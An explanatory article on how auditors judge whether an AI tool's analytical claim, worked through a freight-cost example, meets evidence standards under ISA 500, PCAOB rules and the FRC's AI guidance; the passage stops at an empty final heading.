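# When an AI-generated analytical claim has enough evidence for an auditor

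## What auditors count as evidence

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation's accounts, systems or operations. The auditor gathers information, tests it and reports a conclusion to people who cannot inspect the records themselves. Most auditing rules concern the amount and quality of support that such a conclusion needs.

Auditors spend much of their time on analytical claims, which are statements about what data show, for example that a cost rose for a particular reason, that a balance looks reasonable, or that no contract in a set contains a certain clause. Accountants and managers once wrote all of these claims, but AI tools (software built on a language model or other machine learning) now produce them too, both for audit firms and for the organisations they audit. These tools can explain a cost increase in seconds, and a wrong explanation reads as smoothly as a right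 one. Auditors have to judge these claims by their general rules on evidence, most of which are older than the tools.

### Who audits, and for whom

Financial statement auditors work for accounting firms outside the organisation they audit. They examine its annual accounts and give an opinion on whether the accounts present a fair picture. Investors and lenders rely on this opinion, which offers reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. Audit risk is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a serious error.

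Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, as employees or contractors, and usually report to its board. They check whether controls work and whether managers handle risks sensibly. For them, an analytical claim is often the finding itself ("the warehouse overpays for overtime") rather than a step towards an opinion on the accounts.

Government auditors examine public bodies' accounts and, in many countries, whether their programmes obey the law and spend money well. For accounts, they use much the same test as private firms do. Under *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), a checklist from the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports national audit offices, the auditor needs enough evidence, of good enough quality, to bring audit risk down to an acceptably low level, and must follow every relevant international auditing standard.

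### A claim about freight

In this invented example, an auditor is examining the accounts of a company that ships goods to its customers. An AI tool writes, "Freight cost rose 12% to £5.6m because shipments rose 12%, so the recorded amount is reasonable." Last year the company made 100,000 shipments at an average cost of £50, or £5.0m in total. Materiality is £200,000 and performance materiality is £150,000.

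Whether the auditor can rely on that sentence depends on a handful of terms with fairly exact meanings.

### Sufficient and appropriate

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt, some with local changes. ISA 500 covers evidence, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, publishes the UK edition. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. This includes information that contradicts the company's account of itself, such as a supplier's statement listing a debt missing from the company's ledger. Missing information can be evidence too in some cases, such as when a manager refuses to sign a statement the auditor has asked for.

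**Sufficiency** is the measure of the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is higher and less where the evidence is better, but a large amount of poor evidence may not make up for its quality. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of companies listed on US markets, goes further and states in *AS 1105* that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. If an auditor asks an AI tool to explain a cost increase five times from the same data, the five explanations together provide roughly as much support as one.

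**Appropriateness** measures the quality of evidence and has two parts. The first, *relevance*, is the logical connection between the information and what the auditor wants to establish. It depends on the direction of the test, which the FRC illustrates with unpaid bills. If the worry is that a company has recorded debts that do not exist, testing the recorded debts is relevant. If the worry is that it has left debts out, testing the recorded ones is useless, because the missing debts are not among them. The auditor has to look at payments made after the year end, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

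*Reliability* is how far the auditor can trust information, given its source, its form and how the auditor obtained it. Information from an independent outside source is generally more reliable than information from inside the company. Likewise, the auditor's own observations are generally more reliable than what someone tells them, documents more reliable than oral accounts, and originals more reliable than copies. All of these rules have exceptions. For example, an independent source may not know much about the matter. Under PCAOB standards, the reliability of documents converted into electronic form depends on the controls over the conversion. An AI tool that reads scanned invoices and enters their amounts in a spreadsheet performs this sort of conversion, so the spreadsheet's reliability depends on the controls over that step.

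### Assertions, misstatements and materiality

A company that records £5.6m of freight cost makes several claims by doing so, although it spells out none of them. Auditors call these implicit claims assertions. The PCAOB sorts them into five groups, and most of them apply to freight in an obvious way:

- *Existence or occurrence*: carriers really made the deliveries, and made them during the year.
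- *Completeness*: the total leaves out nothing, including deliveries in the last days of the year for which no bill had arrived.
- *Valuation or allocation*: the amounts are right.
- *Rights and obligations*: any unpaid freight bills are debts of this company and not of somebody else.
- *Presentation and disclosure*: the cost appears under the proper heading.

Evidence for one assertion often does not support another. Counting the boxes in a warehouse shows that the stock exists, but not what it is worth. The word "reasonable" in the AI tool's sentence is awkward for an auditor partly because it leaves unclear which assertion the tool's figures are supposed to support.

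A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts show and what the accounting rules require, whether by mistake or fraud. It is usually a wrong amount, but a missing note or a cost under the wrong heading also counts.

Materiality is the size of error that could change the decisions of people who use the accounts, and the auditor sets it by judgement for each audit. If materiality is £200,000, an isolated £5,000 error in freight would be unlikely to change a lender's decision, but a £300,000 error could. Some smaller errors still matter because of their nature, for instance when they hide a fraud or turn a loss into a profit.

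Performance materiality is an amount below materiality that the auditor uses in testing to reduce the chance that small errors together exceed materiality. Suppose materiality is £200,000, and one account is wrong by £160,000 and another by £60,000 in the same direction. Each error is below materiality, but together they come to £220,000. An auditor who let every difference under £200,000 pass could miss both. An auditor working to £150,000 would have a good chance of catching the larger one, and the remaining £60,000 would be well below materiality. Small errors could still add up unnoticed, since four undetected errors of £60,000 would also exceed materiality.

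### When information becomes evidence

The standards now in force define evidence as information that the auditor *uses*. The PCAOB definition expressly covers information from audit procedures and from other sources. Neither text includes testing in its definition.

In August 2026 the IAASB published a draft revision of ISA 500 that would change what counts as audit evidence. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, according to a consultation paper from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Staff at AUASB (2026), writing for a board meeting in March, described this as an "input-output model", with information as the input and evidence as the output. The procedures can be inspecting a document, watching a stock count,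 writing to a bank to confirm a balance, redoing a calculation, carrying out a control again, comparing figures with one another, or questioning people. They include work to establish that the information is relevant and reliable.

The change in definition matters less in practice than it may seem, because ISA 500 already requires auditors to consider whether information is relevant and reliable. When the information comes from the company's own systems, they must evaluate whether it is reliable enough for their purposes, if necessary by obtaining evidence that it is accurate and complete. An auditor who files an untested report and relies on it is already falling short. The draft would require auditors to "evaluate" relevance and reliability in every case, rather than "consider" them, and it lists attributes of reliability to take into account. It would also stop a team from treating an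 untested item as weak evidence and giving it a little weight, which the present wording could allow. The item would have no weight until someone had done some work on it. Auditors can already adopt this stricter meaning under the current rules.

Seen this way, the tool's sentence about freight is an input, and its confident wording and tidy percentages make it neither more relevant nor more reliable. The closest equivalent in ordinary audit work is a manager's answer when the auditor asks why a cost went up. Auditors call this inquiry. Under the FRC's standard, inquiry alone ordinarily does not give sufficient evidence that a material misstatement is absent. The PCAOB's rule is stricter, because questioning company staff is never enough by itself for any relevant assertion. Both standards also define inquiry as seeking information from knowledgeable *persons*. A manager has usually seen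 some of the events, can explain how they came to believe what they said, and may face consequences for lying to an auditor. It is hard to see why an AI tool's unsupported output should count for more than the manager's word.

A manager may be speaking from memory, while the tool may have processed every shipment record and invoice of the year. If it has, its output is more like the result of a calculation, which is a recognised audit procedure. The support then comes from the calculation and the records that went into it, both of which the auditor can examine. The sentence reporting the result adds no support, and a language model can write the same sentence without having calculated anything. The input-output idea does not exclude AI tools from audit procedures. Draft guidance that the AUASB circulated in March gives examples of auditors using technology to match selected items to invoices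 and to rerun automated controls, and it leaves the auditor's responsibilities the same whether the work is done by hand or by machine.

The auditor's responsibilities also depend on who ran the tool. If the audited company ran it, the output is "information produced by the entity", meaning information the company generates or processes in its own systems. The PCAOB then expects the auditor to test the output's accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. If the auditor ran the tool, the auditor still has to judge the output and the data behind it, and the audit firm is responsible for choosing a suitable tool.

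### The rules in force

Four international standards and their US counterparts govern most of the work on an analytical claim.

| Subject | International standard in force | Draft revision of August 2026? | US (PCAOB) standard in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit evidence | ISA 500 | Yes | AS 1105 |
| Analytical procedures (testing figures against expected relationships) | ISA 520 | Yes | AS 2305 |
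| Responses to the risks the auditor has identified | ISA 330 | Yes | AS 2301 |
| Documentation of the work | ISA 230 | No | AS 1215 |

The UK edition of ISA 500 has applied to accounting periods ending on or after 15 December 2010, with updates since. The FRC lists the September 2025 version as current on its web page for the standard, *ISA (UK) 500* (2025).

The US standard on evidence has changed more recently. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) announced amendments that cover, among other things, electronic information a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor, such as a data file from a bank. The auditor must either understand where the information came from and find out whether the company altered it, or test the controls over its handling. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), this requirement applies to fiscal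 years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for many companies it will first apply to the audit of calendar year 2026.

US government auditors follow the Yellow Book, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) standards that require sufficient, appropriate evidence for findings and conclusions. Internal auditors follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, which require relevant, reliable and sufficient information. An untested AI answer would fail both standards because no one has shown that it is reliable.

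### The drafts and their timetable

The IAASB unanimously approved the drafts of ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520 in June 2026, according to its October status page (IAASB, 2026). Its 5 August announcement opened them for public comment until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). National bodies are also collecting views, and the AUASB set its deadline a month before the IAASB's so that it could prepare a submission.

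The IAASB aims to finish the standards in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). They would apply to accounting periods that begin at least about 18 months after approval, and the board has asked respondents whether that is long enough. If it approves the texts in December 2027, the earliest starting point would be about June 2029, so a company with a January to December year would first be audited under the new rules for 2030. A revision of ISA 320, the standard on materiality, would come later. The IAASB plans to start gathering information for it in 2027 and to issue a final text in 2029.

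None of the drafts sets rules specific to AI. The IAASB concluded that standards based on principles would stay useful longer than standards based on a technology. It put its advice on technological tools into guidance, which for ISA 500 is an appendix. The IAASB is also writing four guides for audit firms on managing the quality of AI-enabled tools, and it hopes to approve all four by June 2027. The guides will be non-authoritative, so they will not add to auditors' obligations.

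Some web pages get the dates wrong. An article on ciferi (2026), a website for auditors, says that revised versions of ISA 500 and ISA 230 take effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, and it describes their supposed requirements paragraph by paragraph. But the same site's *ISA effective date tracker* lists ISA 230, 330, 500 and 520 in their current versions. The mistake probably arose because revised standards on fraud (ISA 240) and on going concern, meaning whether a company can stay in business (ISA 570), do take effect on that date, and the consultation on the drafts closes the same day. An auditor planning a 2027 audit should use the existing ISA 500.

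The current proposal for ISA 500 can also be confused with an older draft. The IAASB published that draft in October 2022, as FM magazine's *IAASB seeks comments on revised audit evidence standard* (2022) reported, and copies and commentaries are still online. The board has since rewritten it. For example, the AUASB staff paper of March 2026 notes that the new version drops a final "stand-back" evaluation and adds requirements on how auditors establish reliability. The new text, the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026), has the label ED-500 (2026) on its cover.

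## Decide how the claim will be used and split it into parts

How much work the AI tool's sentence about freight needs depends on how the auditor will use it. If the auditor only uses it to prepare questions for the logistics manager, a mistake may lead to little more than an awkward meeting. If the auditor files it as the reason for accepting £5.6m of cost, a mistake could leave a material error in the accounts. It therefore makes sense to decide the use before collecting evidence. The auditor can then split the sentence into smaller claims, because some will be quick to support from the records and others will have little support there.

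### The evidence depends on the use

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, is based on the same idea. Generative AI produces content such as text in response to instructions, and agentic AI carries out several steps towards a goal with some freedom to choose them. The FRC wrote the guidance for specialists who build AI tools inside audit firms, but an auditor checking a single claim can use the same reasoning. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator and as a codification of good practice.

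According to the FRC, how confident an auditor needs to be in an AI output depends on how the auditor will use it and rely on it. An output can point the auditor towards risks, select items for testing, or support a conclusion directly. The FRC gives worked examples of the first two uses. For outputs that will themselves serve as audit evidence, it instead says the auditor must apply the usual test of sufficiency and appropriateness, which means weighing the quantity and quality of the evidence and not only its reliability. The FRC also assumes that a firm approves a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising documents would not cover explaining cost increases.

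The FRC's web copy of the guidance shows why the intended use matters. An AI tool converted the PDF into a web page, no person checked the result, and the FRC warns readers not to treat the page as definitive. The page is good enough for finding a passage, but anyone who wants to quote the passage should open the PDF.

### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

Auditors often read a company's board minutes to learn where the accounts might be wrong. In the FRC's example, a hypothetical audit firm builds a tool that summarises the minutes and picks out the matters most relevant to the audit.

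The tool first cuts the minutes into passages and gives each one a fixed identifier so that the summary can cite its sources. A language model summarises each meeting separately, then reads the whole period's minutes together to find themes that emerge only across meetings, and merges the results. The firm instructs the model to include a matter when in doubt, to add nothing from outside the minutes, and to cite the passage behind each point.

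The auditor still has to read the minutes. Where the summary conflicts with what the auditor already knew, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor rereads the cited passages closely. The tool therefore saves less reading than one might expect. Its main benefit is directing the auditor's attention, and it may turn up something the auditor would have missed.

The firm considered a more complex system, with summaries good enough that nobody would need to read the minutes. It doubted that current models could reach that quality consistently, and it judged the simpler tool plus a human reader more efficient. Because the auditor reads the minutes, the firm can tolerate more mistakes from the tool. If the summary leaves out a lawsuit that the board discussed in June, the auditor may still find it in the minutes.

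### Contracts: nobody reviews each score

In the FRC's other example, the hypothetical firm builds a tool to find the customer contracts where a revenue error is most likely. Auditors often test a sample of contracts to see whether the company has recorded revenue correctly, and they want the sample to include these contracts.

A language model reads every contract and extracts specified content. Some content indicates risk just by being present, such as a bonus, a refund term or a contract length above a set limit. The model evaluates other content, such as terms that affect whether the customer takes control of the goods gradually or all at once, using a separate prompt for each indicator. An ordinary calculation then turns the results into a risk score for each contract, and every contract above a threshold goes into the auditor's sample.

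The auditor considers whether the selection fits what they know of the company, and answers questions when the tool refers a case to them that the model scored with low confidence. The firm does not ask the auditor to check each score. The auditor then tests the selected contracts, which produces the evidence about revenue.

A score can be wrong in two ways, with very different consequences. Suppose a company has 500 contracts, 40 of which carry a real risk, and the tool selects 60, including 36 of the 40. The 24 unnecessary selections take up some of the auditor's time, but the four risky contracts that the tool missed receive no testing under this procedure. The firm can lower the threshold to catch more of the risky contracts, but the sample will be larger.

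The firm has to know how well the tool finds risky contracts. To decide how much assurance the tool's selection must provide, the firm starts with the assurance it needs about revenue, then allows for what other procedures will provide and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. Since no person reviews each score, the firm relies heavily on how the tool performed when the firm tested it before use. During the audit testing, auditors also have to watch for signs of risk in the contracts the tool did not select.

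A less accurate tool can be the better choice. The FRC accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure as a whole would leave less audit risk than the alternatives. A tool that reads all 500 contracts and misses four risky ones may well do better than a person who can read only 50.

### When the claim is the conclusion

If an auditor accepts the freight sentence as it stands, nobody rereads the source afterwards and no testing of selected items follows. The auditor would therefore have to obtain all the support for the sentence before relying on it.

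The same tool could serve the other purposes with less support. It could list the 40 most expensive shipments for the auditor to compare with carriers' invoices, or flag the £0.6m rise in freight for attention because it is four times performance materiality. But reassuring output needs care even at the planning stage. If the tool reports nothing unusual about freight and the auditor plans no work there as a result, the auditor has in effect used the output as a conclusion.

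The way a claim is used can change during an audit. For example, a junior auditor might paste the tool's explanation into the planning notes as a starting point, and three months later a colleague might copy it into the results section. Writing down the intended use at the start makes this easier to spot.

### Faulty output, misuse and faulty methods

The FRC sorts the risks of AI tools into three categories. *Deficient output* means the tool gets something wrong. *Misuse* means the output is fine but a person misunderstands what it means or how to use it. *Non-compliant methodology* means the audit firm's methods allow uses of the tool that fall short of auditing standards, even when the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions.

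For deficient output, the FRC lists five kinds of error that language models make. Each could occur in an explanation of freight costs:

- *Hallucination*: the tool makes up information, such as a carrier's price notice that does not exist.
- *Omission*: the tool leaves out something that belongs in the answer, such as a new carrier whose bills arrive in a separate file.
- *Distortion*: the tool misrepresents its source. A contract allows price rises of up to 5%, and the tool reports that prices rose 5%.
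- *Faulty reasoning*: the tool draws a conclusion that its information does not support. It notices that cost and shipments both rose 12% and infers that the recorded amount is right.
- *Inconsistency*: the tool contradicts itself, or changes an earlier answer without a reason. It gives 112,000 shipments in one paragraph and 110,000 in another.

Some of these errors are easier to find than others. An auditor can search for the price notice and find that there isn't one, and can check the 5% against the contract. An omission leaves nothing in the answer to check, so the auditor has to start from the source records. The FRC attributes omissions partly to the limit on how much text a model can consider at once, so they are a particular concern when the tool works through long documents.

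An auditor can misuse an output even when it is perfect. In an example from the FRC, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the lease sections. The auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations that the company may have to record as liabilities. An auditor could make a similar mistake with the freight sentence, because the tool may have compared two totals correctly without anyone considering whether some bills are missing from both the ledger and the tool's data.

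Misuse may also be the hardest risk to deal with. Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology faculty board of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), called it particularly tricky in the institute's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). He argued that auditors need practical training in the software and need to learn how much judgement and scepticism to apply to its output. He was disappointed by how little the FRC wrote about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the same article, Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, said smaller firms lack the teams of specialists that the FRC describes and depend on outside suppliers for both tools and methods. He found too little in the guidance for these firms.

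A firm creates the methodology risk when, for example, its manual lets staff replace a required test with an AI explanation. The FRC warns that an AI procedure may cover every item in a population while giving less conclusive information about each one than a traditional test would. A tool that has processed 112,000 shipment records has more coverage than an auditor who has compared 40 shipments with their invoices and delivery notes, but the auditor knows much more about those 40. The FRC thinks it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of support numerically, and leaves the comparison to professional judgement.

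### How often models guess

Some hallucinations start with a question that the model cannot answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how models respond to such questions. The test's 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in fields including business and law, and each had a short, exact answer. The models worked from memory, without documents or tools, and were told to answer only if they were confident.

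The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. Their "hallucination rate" takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and gives the share on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partly correct answer or none:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

In October 2026 the company launched a harder version of the test, without the questions that had become too easy. The rate differs widely between leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

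A hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 12 of the 21 in every hundred that it did not get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered only 58% correctly but gave wrong answers to about 5%. Carbon's smaller share of wrong answers has some appeal for an auditor, who can usually do something about a blank but may not notice a wrong figure.

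The rate also changes quickly from one version to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, and two months later the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher again. The rate depends on settings too. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. An auditor can therefore learn little from a rate without knowing the exact model, version and setting that the tool uses.

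Even then, the test is very different from audit work. An audit tool normally has the company's records in front of it, and the auditor wants to know whether it reads them correctly, calculates correctly and leaves nothing out. AA-Omniscience doesn't test any of this, and Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of models hold in other settings. Omission, for example, seems to be a separate weakness. GPT-6.2 Sol dropped 14 points on a question-answering test within Artificial Analysis' coding index because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor. Two of Artificial Analysis' other tests are closer to an auditor's needs, though neither tests auditing. In one, models answer quantitative questions from spreadsheets and documents. In the other, on legal work, graders compare each piece of work with its source documents and give no credit if it contains a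 material hallucination.

The guessing rates are relevant to one safeguard in the contract example, the firm's instruction that the model ask a person when it is unsure. This works only if the model detects its uncertainty and then asks. In AA-Omniscience, models given much the same instruction often answered anyway. Those rates cannot be applied to contracts, because contract terms are different from memory questions. But a firm that relies on this safeguard should test it on deliberately ambiguous contracts, as the hypothetical firm does.

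### Five kinds of claim

The contract tool's designers separated finding the text, evaluating it and calculating the score so they could instruct the model differently for each step and test each one. An auditor can split a finished sentence similarly. Most analytical claims consist of retrieved facts, calculations, causal explanations, judgements and statements that something is absent, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

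A retrieved fact is something the tool copied from a record, such as a ledger total or a contract date. The auditor needs the record itself and some reason to trust it. Comparing the fact with the record shows whether the tool copied it correctly. Checking whether the record is right is a separate step and usually takes more work.

To check a calculation, the auditor needs the inputs and the method, and can then redo it. The choice of method is also worth checking, because the average and the median of the same shipments can differ considerably. The FRC notes that language models are often not strong at computation on their own, and it recommends that they pass the work to a calculating tool. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK gave similar advice in the ICAEW article, suggesting that firms let the generative AI take in the information and build something more rules-based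 to analyse the data. This also helps the auditor, who can read a formula and run it again.

Causal explanations need much more support. The auditor needs evidence that the supposed cause occurred, that it was large enough to produce the effect, and that no other cause explains the change as well or better. A correlation between two figures is not enough on its own. Much of the evidence may be outside the data the tool had, such as in a carrier's price list or an email about a warehouse closure.

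In a judgement, someone applies a standard to facts. "Reasonable", "unusual" and "high risk" are judgements, so an auditor cannot test them until someone states the standard. The auditor also needs support for the facts and an account of any contrary evidence. The decision has to be the auditor's own. One of the FRC's examples of misuse is an auditor treating a risk assessment tool's output as a conclusion when the firm meant it to inform the auditor's judgement.

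Statements of absence, such as "no contract in this set contains a refund clause", are hard to support because there is no passage to point to. The auditor needs evidence that the set of contracts is complete and that the search would have found a refund clause if there had been one. A search for the word "refund" could miss contracts that call refunds "credits" or "repayments". The chance of a false report also depends on how many contracts contain the clause. If the tool misses one clause in ten, and exactly one contract has such a clause, there is a 10% chance that the tool wrongly reports none. If three contracts have one, the chance of missing all three is 0.1%, provided that the misses are independent. They may not be independent if the contracts were written from the same template, because they probably share the same odd wording, and a tool that misses the clause in one will tend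 to miss it in all of them.

Some claims imply that something is absent without stating it. In the contract example, a low risk score implies that the contract contains few or none of the listed terms.

### The freight claim in six parts

The tool wrote, "Freight cost rose 12% to £5.6m because shipments rose 12%, so the recorded amount is reasonable." An auditor can split this into six claims.

| Part | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs |
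|---|---|---|
| 1. This year's freight cost is £5.6m | Retrieved fact | The freight account in the ledger, and support for its accuracy and completeness |
| 2. Last year's freight cost was £5.0m | Retrieved fact | Last year's audited accounts |
| 3. Cost rose 12% | Calculation | Both totals, unrounded, and a recalculation |
| 4. Shipments rose 12% | Calculation from two retrieved counts | Shipment records for both years, counted in the same way |
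| 5. The extra shipments caused the rise in cost | Causal explanation | Evidence about prices, distances, weights and other possible causes |
| 6. The recorded amount is reasonable | Judgement | Support for the other parts, a stated assertion, and a limit on the difference the auditor will accept |

Part 2 is easy to miss because the tool's output leaves out last year's cost. The auditor has to supply that figure to check the percentage change.

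The wording of part 1 also needs care, because the ledger can show only that the company *recorded* £5.6m. The auditor is testing whether freight really cost that much, and the tool has only repeated the recorded figure.

In part 3, the 12% rise is £0.6m divided by £5.0m. Because £5.6m is a rounded figure, the true total could be anywhere from £5.55m to £5.65m, and the rise anywhere from 11% to 13%. The range for the total is £100,000 wide, two thirds of performance materiality, so the auditor should take the unrounded total from the ledger.

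Part 4 is true only if the company made 112,000 shipments this year and 100,000 last year. These counts probably come from a shipping system, not the accounts, so the auditor has to find out what the system counts as a shipment. If it counted an order sent in two boxes as one shipment last year and as two this year, the count could rise even if the company made no more deliveries.

The claim depends mostly on part 5, and the tool has given almost no support for that part. Dividing £5.6m by 112,000 gives £50, exactly last year's average cost per shipment. The tool does not mention that its explanation depends on this average staying the same. Its figures fit three possibilities equally well. Carriers may have kept their prices unchanged. Higher prices and shorter journeys may have cancelled each other out. Or prices may have risen while some of the year's bills never reached the ledger, in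 which case the match between the two percentages would be a warning sign.

Part 6 depends on all the earlier parts and adds a standard missing from the tool's output. It also implies that no large bill is missing. If part 5 were wrong, £5.6m might still be the right amount for some other reason, but the auditor would not yet have support for it.

The parts an auditor needs to check depend on how the claim will be used. Part 1 is enough for an auditor who only wants a reason to ask about freight. An auditor who wants the sentence to support the recorded amount needs all six, and could sensibly begin with part 4 because it takes fairly little work to check. If shipments rose by some other percentage, the tool's explanation is wrong whatever the ledger shows.

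## Test the data the AI tool used

The AI tool's statement that shipments rose 12% depends on two counts of shipments. If the tool read the wrong records, a correct calculation will still give a wrong percentage, and reading the explanation more closely will not reveal the mistake. An auditor who plans to rely on the explanation should test the records before looking at the analysis.

How much testing the data needs depends on how the auditor will use it. Information used to look for errors in the accounts needs more work on its reliability than information used to identify risks. The PCAOB made this point when it amended AS 1105 in 2024, and its reasoning appears in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024).

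### Relevance and level of detail

Under AS 1105, the relevance of evidence depends on the design of the test, its timing, and the level of detail in the information. The PCAOB added the level of detail in its 2024 amendments, using the example of a company that values home loans by the worth of the homes securing them. Home sales figures broken down by location would probably be more relevant than figures that mix homes with commercial property.

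A single annual count of shipments may be too coarse to explain freight costs. A parcel sent across town and a pallet sent abroad each count as one shipment, so a company that switched from pallets to parcels could ship more often and pay less. Records that show destination and weight would be more relevant. Even an accurate file cannot support a claim about the full year if it was extracted in October.

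### Five attributes of reliability

The draft ISA 500 of August 2026 names five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.

In the freight example, an *accurate* record gives the right date, destination and weight for a shipment. A *complete* set of records includes everything the test needs. A file can be accurate in every row and still lack a whole depot's shipments for March. An *authentic* document comes from the source it appears to come from, and nobody has altered it without authority. A signed file history can help establish authenticity, but an authentic file may still contain wrong figures.

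*Bias* can enter when somebody chooses what the auditor sees. A manager might supply accurate, authentic records, but only from the depots where costs went to plan. *Credibility* concerns the source. A carrier is a credible source for its own prices, but less so for the claim that they are the lowest in the market.

AUASB notes in its summary of the draft that the attributes are not a checklist. The auditor decides which are "of significance in the circumstances", given the purpose of the procedure. Accuracy and completeness probably matter most for a list of 100,000 shipments, while authenticity may matter more for a single letter in which a carrier waives a large surcharge. Under the draft, auditors need not consider the authenticity of every record. Similarly, AS 1105 does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must change their procedures if there are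 signs that a document may not be genuine.

Some of this addresses criticism of the IAASB's 2022 draft. GTIL (2023), the international organisation of the Grant Thornton accounting firms, objected that the draft made all the attributes seem equally important for every source. It also warned that audit quality would suffer if the standard lost its specific requirement on the accuracy and completeness of the company's own information. The 2026 draft keeps that requirement and leaves the choice of other attributes to the auditor's judgement.

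The new draft would also require auditors to obtain evidence about reliability, either by testing the controls over the information or by performing other procedures. For example, if the warehouse system will not print a carrier's label until it has given the shipment a number, an auditor could test that control or instead compare some shipments with the carriers' own records. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), which sets that country's auditing standards, lists additional work on reliability among the possible costs. It also expects smaller audit firms to face proportionately higher costs.

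### When the auditor's tool analyses company data

If the audit firm runs the AI tool on the company's records, those records are usually information produced by the entity. AS 1105 requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of such information, or the controls over its accuracy and completeness, and to evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

The relevant controls often include IT general controls, which govern, for example, who can change a program or its data, and automated application controls, which are checks built into a particular program. Several commenters thought the PCAOB's 2023 proposal required auditors to test these controls and find them effective before considering any electronic information reliable. The Board replied that it had not meant this. An auditor of a small company with informal controls can test the information directly.

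Errors can also arise when data move from the company's system to the tool. The person who extracts a report chooses the dates, the depots and whether to include cancelled shipments. The auditor should obtain those settings or watch the person run the report. After loading the file into the tool, the auditor can compare the number of rows and the total of an amount column with those in the original. Some programs drop rows beyond a size limit without warning, and a language model may process only part of a long file.

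For cost data, the auditor can also compare the total with the ledger. If the freight bills in the file add up to less than the £5.6m in the ledger, either the file lacks some bills or the ledger balance includes other items. Either way, the tool cannot fully explain the balance from that file.

### Outside data that passes through the company

Some of the information in a company's systems comes from outside, such as the invoices and delivery records that carriers send to the company. Outside information is generally more reliable than the company's own, but the company could have changed these records before giving them to the auditor. Before the 2024 amendments, the PCAOB had no specific requirement for outside information that auditors receive through the company.

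Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, in force for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, now covers such information when the company provides it in electronic form. A footnote names shipping documents as an example. The auditor must do two things:

1. Understand where the company got the information and how it received, stored and processed it, including any changes it made.
2. Test the information to find out whether the company modified it, and evaluate the effect of any modifications. Alternatively, the auditor can test the controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

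Paragraph .10A concerns the information, so it applies whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI tool reads the carriers' files. The amendments do not address matters specific to AI.

To look for modifications, the auditor can compare the company's version with what the company originally received, or with information obtained directly from the outside source. Some modifications are harmless, such as the Board's example of a change from the European date format to the American one. Deleting records or improperly altering amounts, quantities or customer details is not harmless, and even a change of date format is harmless only if the next program reads the dates correctly. If a tool reads 05/01 as 1 May when the shipment left on 5 January, it puts the shipment in the wrong quarter.

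PCAOB's staff guidance *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (October 2025) describes a case in which an auditor tests whether a company's recorded sales really happened. The risk of error is moderate, and the auditor has found no fraud risk. The company receives data on customers' payments from its bank through a daily automated feed, converts the data to another format and keeps them in its main business software. The auditor uses technology to compare every settled sale with the payment data.

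This comparison covers all the settled sales, but it cannot show whether the payment data are reliable, because the company has processed them. The auditor therefore has to test them. The auditor can compare a selection of payments with the electronic bank statements, which were already found reliable in the audit of cash, or test the company's controls over the feed. The staff also allow a combination of the two.

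In the first approach, called vouching, the auditor starts from the company's data and checks it against the source. This can find payments that someone altered or invented, but not payments missing from the feed. To find those, the auditor would have to start from the bank statements and look for each payment in the company's data, which is called tracing. Vouching suits the staff's example because the concern there is sales that did not happen. With freight, missing items are at least as much of a concern, so the auditor would also need to trace carriers' records into the company's files.

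### The firms' objections and the Board's reply

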